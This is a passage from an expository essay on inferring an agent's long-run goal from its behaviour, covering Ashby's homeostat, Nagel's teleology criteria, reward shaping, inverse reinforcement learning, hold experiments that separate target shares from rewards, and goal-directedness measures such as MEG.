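An early paper on the principle, *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, starts from the simpler idea that an adaptive agent has to stay within a bounded region of states. If it leaves that region, like a fish out of water, it loses the traits that define it. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics, held a similar view. In *Design for a Brain* (1952), he called quantities such as body temperature and blood sugar essential variables, because an organism survives only while they stay within certain limits.

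Ashby's limits set a target region but don't specify how a variable should be distributed within it, so a temperature that stays at 37 degrees and one that drifts between 36.5 and 37.5 may be equally acceptable. The stable distribution that an observer records may then be a by-product of the limits and the usual disturbances. An experiment could distinguish a target region from a target distribution by changing the disturbances so that the distribution shifts but stays within the limits. If the organism has a target distribution, it should act to restore it, but it has no reason to respond if it only has to stay within the limits.

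Ashby also built a machine that could adapt to a change that defeats the thermostat. His homeostat had four linked units, each with a needle that was supposed to stay near the centre. When a needle strayed too far, a switch kept giving that unit new random connections until the needles settled. If Ashby reversed a connection, much like turning a heater into a cooler, the machine searched until it found settings that worked again. It needed no model of what had changed, although the search could be slow.

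Philosophers have described goal-directed behaviour in similar terms. In *Teleology Revisited* (1977), Ernest Nagel discusses two of its features. Plasticity means that a system can reach its goal by different routes or from different starting points. Persistence means that changes within the system compensate for disturbances, so it keeps to its goal. If persistence requires only a return after a disturbance, the gas has both features.

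Nagel saw a similar problem with a pendulum, which returns to its lowest point from any angle. He therefore added the condition that the disturbance and the response must be able to vary independently. In a pendulum they can't, because the displacement fixes the restoring force. The regulated machine meets this condition, because a breakdown probability of 0.2 is compatible with any repair probability, and only the regulator links the two. The catalyst fails it, because it can't speed up a reaction in one direction without speeding it up equally in the other.

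## Working out which long-run goal a system has from its behaviour

An operator repairs her machine whenever it wears out. She may want output, enjoy repairs, or have promised the repair crew a sixth of the hours. Even if we know she has a goal, watching her may not show which one it is.

Inverse reinforcement learning is the study of how to infer a reward function from behaviour. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) distinguishes two obstacles. Different policies can produce the same record of behaviour, and different goals can lead to the same policy. A longer record helps with the first obstacle but not the second.

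### Rewards that rank policies alike

Adding a constant to every reward raises the gain of every policy by that constant, so their ranking stays the same. A less obvious change adds φ(Sₜ₊₁) − φ(Sₜ) to the reward at each step, where φ is any bounded function of the state. Over T steps, the additions come to

[φ(S₁) − φ(S₀)] + [φ(S₂) − φ(S₁)] + … + [φ(S_T) − φ(S_{T−1})] = φ(S_T) − φ(S₀).

Every intermediate value of φ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and last values remain. If φ always lies between −M and M, the total lies between −2M and 2M. Divided by T, this total tends to zero as T grows, so every policy has the same gain as before from every starting state.

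For the repair machine, let φ be 10 when the machine is good and 0 when it is worn. A repair then brings an extra 10, and a good machine loses 10 in the fifth of steps in which it wears out:

| Action | Original reward | Average reward after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Run a good machine | 10 | 8 |
| Run a worn machine | 4 | 4 |
| Repair a worn machine | −2 | 8 |

Always repairing has a gain of 8 and never repairing has a gain of 4 under both reward functions. Under the first, repairs are a cost that the operator accepts for the sake of output, while under the second she values a repair as much as an hour with a good machine.

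The function φ has to be bounded. If the state included a count of all running hours and φ were that count, the change would add one unit of reward for every running hour, which could easily alter the ranking. Even a bounded φ can affect ties. Suppose an agent chooses between two rooms that it can never leave, both with a gain of 5. If φ is 100 in the first room and 0 elsewhere, entering the first room gives a one-time bonus of 100, so that choice now has the higher bias. The discounted version of this change gradually subtracts the bonus while the agent stays in the room. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that it therefore changes every policy's total by the same amount from a given start.

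Designers use such changes, known as reward shaping, to speed up learning. Jiang, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal-Logic-Based Reward Shaping for Continuing Learning Tasks*, introduced the first version for average reward, in which φ can also depend on the action. In one example, a cleaning robot looks for trash, which tends to appear near people, and the designer advises it to keep people in view. They found that the robot learns the best policy even when the advice is imperfect, but a robot that must always obey the advice does not. An observer who read the shaped reward could easily mistake the advice for the goal.

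If the operator always acts optimally, the ambiguity is even greater. With a repair cost of c, always repairing has a gain of (50 − c)/6, which is more than 4 whenever c is below 26. Her behaviour therefore shows only that a repair costs her no more than 26.

An agent's mistakes can reveal more about its goal if it picks better actions more often, with probabilities that depend exponentially on the actions' values. How often it picks worse actions then shows how much worse they are. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), if such an agent faces a discounted problem, two rewards that produce the same choice probabilities can differ only by a function like φ. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a similar result for runs of fixed length and adds that rewards for cases that never occur also remain undetermined. Both results require knowing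 how the agent's choice probabilities depend on the actions' values.

### What the shares reveal

A long enough record of a system's behaviour gives its occupancy, the share of time it spends in each state. Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues (2025) note in *Learning from Observation*, a survey of imitation learning, that many rewards can explain the policy that produced it. The occupancy rules out only the rewards under which some other policy would get more reward.

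If the occupancy is a corner of the set of possible occupancies, many rewards could explain it. For example, an operator might always use the gentle setting on the machine that has a gentle and a hard one. If gentle running earns 10 and repair earns nothing, this is optimal as long as hard running earns no more than 15. Many distribution goals could also explain it. The machine can run at most 75% of the time, so an operator with a target of 75%, 80% or 90% would always use the gentle setting.

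A mixed occupancy is more informative. If the operator chooses between the settings by coin toss, the machine is under repair 40% of the time. A plain reward makes this optimal only if hard running earns exactly 15, because every policy then averages 7.5. If an engineer then cuts the breakdown probability of the hard setting from 0.30 to 0.28, "always hard" would average about 7.8, so an operator who wants only this reward should switch to it. If she instead chooses the hard setting in 56% of running hours, which keeps repairs at 40%, a target for the share of repairs explains her behaviour better. A series of exact ties becomes a less plausible explanation with each further environment in which she keeps mixing.

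Other explanations also predict mixtures:

- **Noise.** An agent that chooses freely between A and B can spend 75% of its time in A because it prefers A but makes mistakes. To test this, add a second button that also leads to B. If the agent chooses among buttons with probabilities in proportion to the exponential of their rewards, the odds go from 3:1 to 3:1:1, and its share of time in A falls to 60%. An agent with a 75/25 target would stay at 75%.
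- **Limited memory.** The reward from the earlier example for visiting B after three steps in A leads to the cycle AAAB. An agent that knows only its present state can't count to three, and does best by leaving A with probability 0.28 and returning from B at once. It spends about 22% of its time in B. If a counter makes it switch to the fixed cycle, it was randomizing because of its memory.
- **Exploration.** A learner may visit B to check whether it has improved. Those visits should become rarer as it learns, unless the environment keeps changing or the designer has fixed the rate of exploration.

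*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, warns that two methods can produce the same policy even though rewards, random shocks and constraints mean different things in each. A good fit to the shares is therefore not enough to choose between their explanations.

Changing the environment also helps to distinguish reward functions. Suppose that repairs succeed only one time in ten. With the original rewards, always repairing now averages 2 per step, so the operator should leave the machine worn and earn 4. With the rewards in the right-hand column of the table, she should keep repairing, because she earns 8 whether the machine is good or under repair. This works only if the second reward function rewards the repair attempt itself. If it instead adds 10 when the machine becomes good and subtracts 10 when it wears out, the additions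 telescope in every environment, and no change of this kind can reveal them.

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that a reward inferred from several environments carries over to new ones if their transition matrices are linearly independent, even when the observer can't identify the reward fully. But behaviour also depends on the agent's model of the world. An operator who keeps making repairs may not have noticed that they now fail. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies this second unknown, which behaviour also determines only partly.

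### Holding the system in one state

A simple experiment can show whether a system keeps track of its past. Suppose it has spent 25% of its time in B so far. It could be a region-seeker, whose goal is to be in either A or B, with no preference between them. It could be a memoryless policy, which picks B with probability 0.25 at each step. Or it could be a tracker, which records its time in B and goes there whenever its share is below 25%. The experimenter holds the system in A for 100 steps, releases it and watches the next 200.

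The region-seeker has been in its target region throughout, so this hypothesis predicts no particular share of steps in B. The memoryless policy returns to 25%, or about 50 of the 200 steps. The tracker needs a quarter of all 300 steps in B, and all 75 must fall in the last 200, so its share there is 37.5%. An earlier record that was on target doesn't change this, because the hold still leaves the tracker 25 visits short.

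The order of the visits is informative too. The tracker goes to B as soon as the experimenter releases it and stays there for 34 steps, when its share first passes 25%. If the experimenter holds it in B instead, it has to spend 300 steps in A before the share is back to 25%. A tracker may also remember only its last 100 steps, in which case the total alone would not give it away:

| Hypothesis | Steps in B out of 200, after a hold in A | Steps in B out of 200, after a hold in B |
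|---|---|---|
| Region-seeker | Any number | Any number |
| Memoryless policy | About 50, scattered | About 50, scattered |
| Tracker with a full record | About 75, starting with 34 in a row | 0 |
| Tracker of the last 100 steps | About 50, in long blocks | About 50, in long blocks |

For the memoryless policy, the standard error of the share over 200 steps is about 3 percentage points, so 37.5% would be four standard errors above 25%. If successive steps are as strongly correlated as those of the first machine in the earlier examples, the standard error is about 6 points, so the experimenter should repeat the hold several times. Repetition also helps to identify a region-seeker, whose share may differ widely between trials. A region-seeker with a steady habit would look just like the memoryless policy, but the test of changed dynamics can show whether anything adjusts the habit to keep the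 share at 25%.

A rebound after the hold can have causes other than a target share. An animal that has not eaten for a day will eat more the next day because it is hungry, and a machine that has run for 100 hours straight may need a longer repair. Varying the length of the hold helps distinguish these cases. After 200 steps in A, a tracker needs to spend half of the next 200 in B, whereas the animal's extra feeding ends when its stomach is full.

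A reward that depends only on the present state can't describe a tracker, unless the state includes the tracker's record. Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, infer history-dependent rewards from behaviour alone. They represent such a reward as a reward machine, a small automaton that changes its internal state as events occur. Because a reward machine has finitely many internal states, it could describe a tracker with limited memory but not one that counts forever.

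### Inferring an average reward

Most methods of inverse reinforcement learning assume that the observed expert discounts future rewards at a known rate. Wu, Ke and Wu (2023) remove this assumption in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with the Average Reward Criterion*. They look for the policy with the most random actions among those that match the expert's long-run averages of chosen features, such as speed or energy use. Their algorithm alternates between improving a policy for the current estimate of the reward and updating that estimate, raising the reward where the expert spends more time than the policy and lowering it where the expert spends less.

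The theory assumes every policy gives an ergodic chain, and it guarantees only that the reward estimate approaches a point where small changes stop helping. The method scored higher than two rival methods on four of the five simulated robots tested. On the humanoid, it scored 7,379, compared with 7,137 for the expert and 3,580 for the better rival. On the four-legged "ant", it scored 4,053, compared with 5,460 for the better rival.

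Wu and colleagues also compared the inferred reward with the true one, using the span of the error, which ignores added constants but not φ. The two reward functions for the repair machine differ by a span of 12, yet each policy has the same gain under both, so a large error by this measure doesn't necessarily change any policy's gain.

The method can't represent a distribution goal, because its rewards depend only on the present state and action. It can still reproduce a 75/25 split, because it favours random actions. For the agent that chooses freely between A and B, it would infer that A is worth ln 3 more than B. It would then wrongly predict that A's share falls from 75% to 60% when someone adds the second button.

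*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (Alkır, Saldı and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to large populations in which each member responds to what the others do. It also assumes ergodic chains and treats the expert's long-run statistics as known. When rewards are weighted sums of known features, the search has no false optima. In two simulated examples, one of malware spread and one of consumer choice, the recovered policies closely matched the expert's.

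In this method, the reward can depend on how the population divides among the states, so it could describe drivers who avoid whichever road is crowded. This is closer to a distribution goal, but it is still a reward for each driver rather than a target for the split. The method also holds the population at the one distribution the observer saw, so the observer can't tell a dislike of crowds from a dislike of that particular road without records from days when the traffic was different.

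*Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (2024) covers distribution goals, because the objective to be inferred can be any concave function of the occupancy. It proves that, in general, no choice of rewards turns such a problem into an ordinary one, as the corner argument suggests. Its occupancies are discounted, so it doesn't directly cover long-run shares.

### Agents and devices

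The methods so far assume that the system has a goal. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) compare this assumption with the alternative that the system only reacts to its inputs. They calculate how probable the observed actions are under a mixture of goals and under a mixture of reflexes. If the two explanations are equally likely beforehand, the ratio of the first probability to the second gives the odds that the system is an agent.

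One test compared two explanations for the movements of a triangle on a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The triangle could be a device, which chooses each move from what lies in front of it and its last move, or an agent, which heads for one of the balloons and sometimes makes a mistake. A device can face 24 situations, which gives about 10¹⁴ possible sets of reflexes. When the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, the odds were still nearly 100,000 to 1 in favour of an agent, because reflexes would rarely get it there at all. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were about 300 million to 1 in favour of a device.

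But a guard who wants to divide his time equally among the squares of a loop would also run in circles. The circling was classified as the behaviour of a "device" only because reflexes explain it better than a wish to reach any of the four balloons does. The general theory allows utility to depend on the whole history, so a goal such as "spend equal time in each square" could be added to the list, though the theory also discounts later steps. With that goal included, the circling might be a borderline case between device and agent. Orseau and colleagues describe the thermostat as borderline too, since "heat when it is cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple.

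Some methods for inferring goals from behaviour allow an agent to change its goal during a run, but each change makes the explanation less probable. This worked well for a triangle that set off for one balloon and then turned towards another. It would work badly for an animal that moves between feeding and resting many times a day, because each move would count as a change of goal and lower the probability further, even if the animal kept to a single long-run target.

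### How well a goal predicts the actions

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much a supposed goal helps to predict what a system does. Given a utility function, they consider the most random policy for each level of expected utility that the system could reach. In an MDP, these policies form a family π_β, where β measures how strongly utility affects the choice of action. The maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) of the observed behaviour is

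max over β of E[Σ (log π_β(a | s) − log(1/n))],

where n is the number of available actions and the sum runs over the steps. It compares the best prediction from the family with a uniform guess. A mouse that always chooses correctly between two directions to reach some cheese scores ln 2, or 0.69. One that chooses correctly 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that moves at random scores zero. Adding a constant to the utility or rescaling it makes no difference.

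MEG gives some odd results when applied to shares of time. An agent that freely chooses A 75% of the time scores 0.13 per step for a utility that favours A. An agent that strictly alternates between A and B holds a perfect 50/50 split, but scores zero for every utility that depends only on the state and stays the same over time. The general definition avoids this because it allows utilities that depend on the whole sequence of states, such as "as close as possible to a 50/50 split over this run". The algorithms for MDPs add up a utility for each state, so they can express such a goal only if the state includes counters.

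In one experiment, an agent had to cross a windy grid to a goal region of one to four squares. As the region grew, the score for the true goal fell, because more policies do well when the goal is easy. The score for the best-fitting goal stayed high because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal than the real one predicted its moves better. An observer could similarly misread the manager who promised the crew at least 40% of the hours. She keeps repairs at exactly 40% because more would reduce output, so her lower limit could look like a target.

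Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure can be objective. Their main objection is that the same behaviour can fit both a goal and a more finely specified version of it. Winning a tennis match, for example, is hard to tell apart from winning it within a certain time. Similarly, the counting policy from the earlier example fits both "90% in the long run" and "90% in every ten steps". They conclude that a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) also accepts that there are generally many ways to interpret the same behaviour as an agent's.

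A score does depend on the candidate goals and the variables, as MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge, but this doesn't make all interpretations equally good. Two goals that fit past behaviour equally well can predict different behaviour after a hold of 100 steps, and the result of that experiment doesn't depend on the observer.

Researchers now apply such measures to language models. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested models on reaching a place on a grid, and found that their moves became less accurate and more random as the grids grew larger and had more obstacles. Randomness is a reasonable sign of failure when the goal is to reach a place, but it would be a misleading one if the goal were to divide time among several places.

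### Side effects

A machine that runs 75% of the time may also use 0.75 litres of oil an hour. If oil use is always exactly proportional to running time, every method described here will fit a goal about oil use just as well as a goal about running time. Telling the two goals apart requires changing that ratio, for instance by installing a filter that halves oil use. A manager who cares about running time will then keep the same schedule, even though oil use has fallen. MacDermott and colleagues suggest a similar remedy, because a true goal should keep predicting behaviour when conditions change, while a spurious one may not.

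A system's goal is harder to distinguish from the means of achieving it. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a decision and its target are independent once some intermediate variables are known, the system appears at least as directed towards those variables as towards the target. Suppose the manager hires mechanics to keep the machine running 75% of the time, and it makes 10 units an hour while running, for an average of 7.5 units an hour. If the number of mechanics affects output only through the share of time the machine runs, she will appear at least as directed towards that share as towards the average output.

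The theorem no longer applies if the machine's speed varies and the manager takes this into account. Her response to a change in speed can then show whether she is holding the share or the output steady, just as scarcer food showed what the foraging animal was regulating.

### The choice of coarse description

The goal an observer infers depends on which states they treat as the same. The operator who tosses a coin to choose between the settings spends 30% of her time running the machine gently, 30% running it hard and 40% on repairs. If the record shows only whether the machine is running, she seems to be aiming for 60% running and 40% not running. If it shows only whether the machine is on the hard setting, she seems to be aiming for 30% on that setting and 70% off it.

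Her response to the improved hard setting shows that dividing her hours into running and repair describes them better than dividing them into hard running and everything else. She used the setting in 56% of running hours, so the share of hard running rose from 30% to 33%, while repairs stayed at 40%.

Stability alone is too easy a test, because a description that merges all the states into one gives a share of 100% in every environment and predicts nothing. At the other extreme, MacDermott and colleagues point out that if the utility may depend on the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score. It is therefore better to look for the finest description that leaves out actions and whose shares stay the same when conditions change.

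Leaving out a state that matters can also make a system appear to have a goal it doesn't have. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* notes that the inferred reward may then reflect the system's beliefs or constraints. For example, the operator may choose the gentle setting on some days because the hard one needs a part that is out of stock. If the record omits the stock, she will appear to prefer a mixture of settings, although she would use the hard setting every day if she could.
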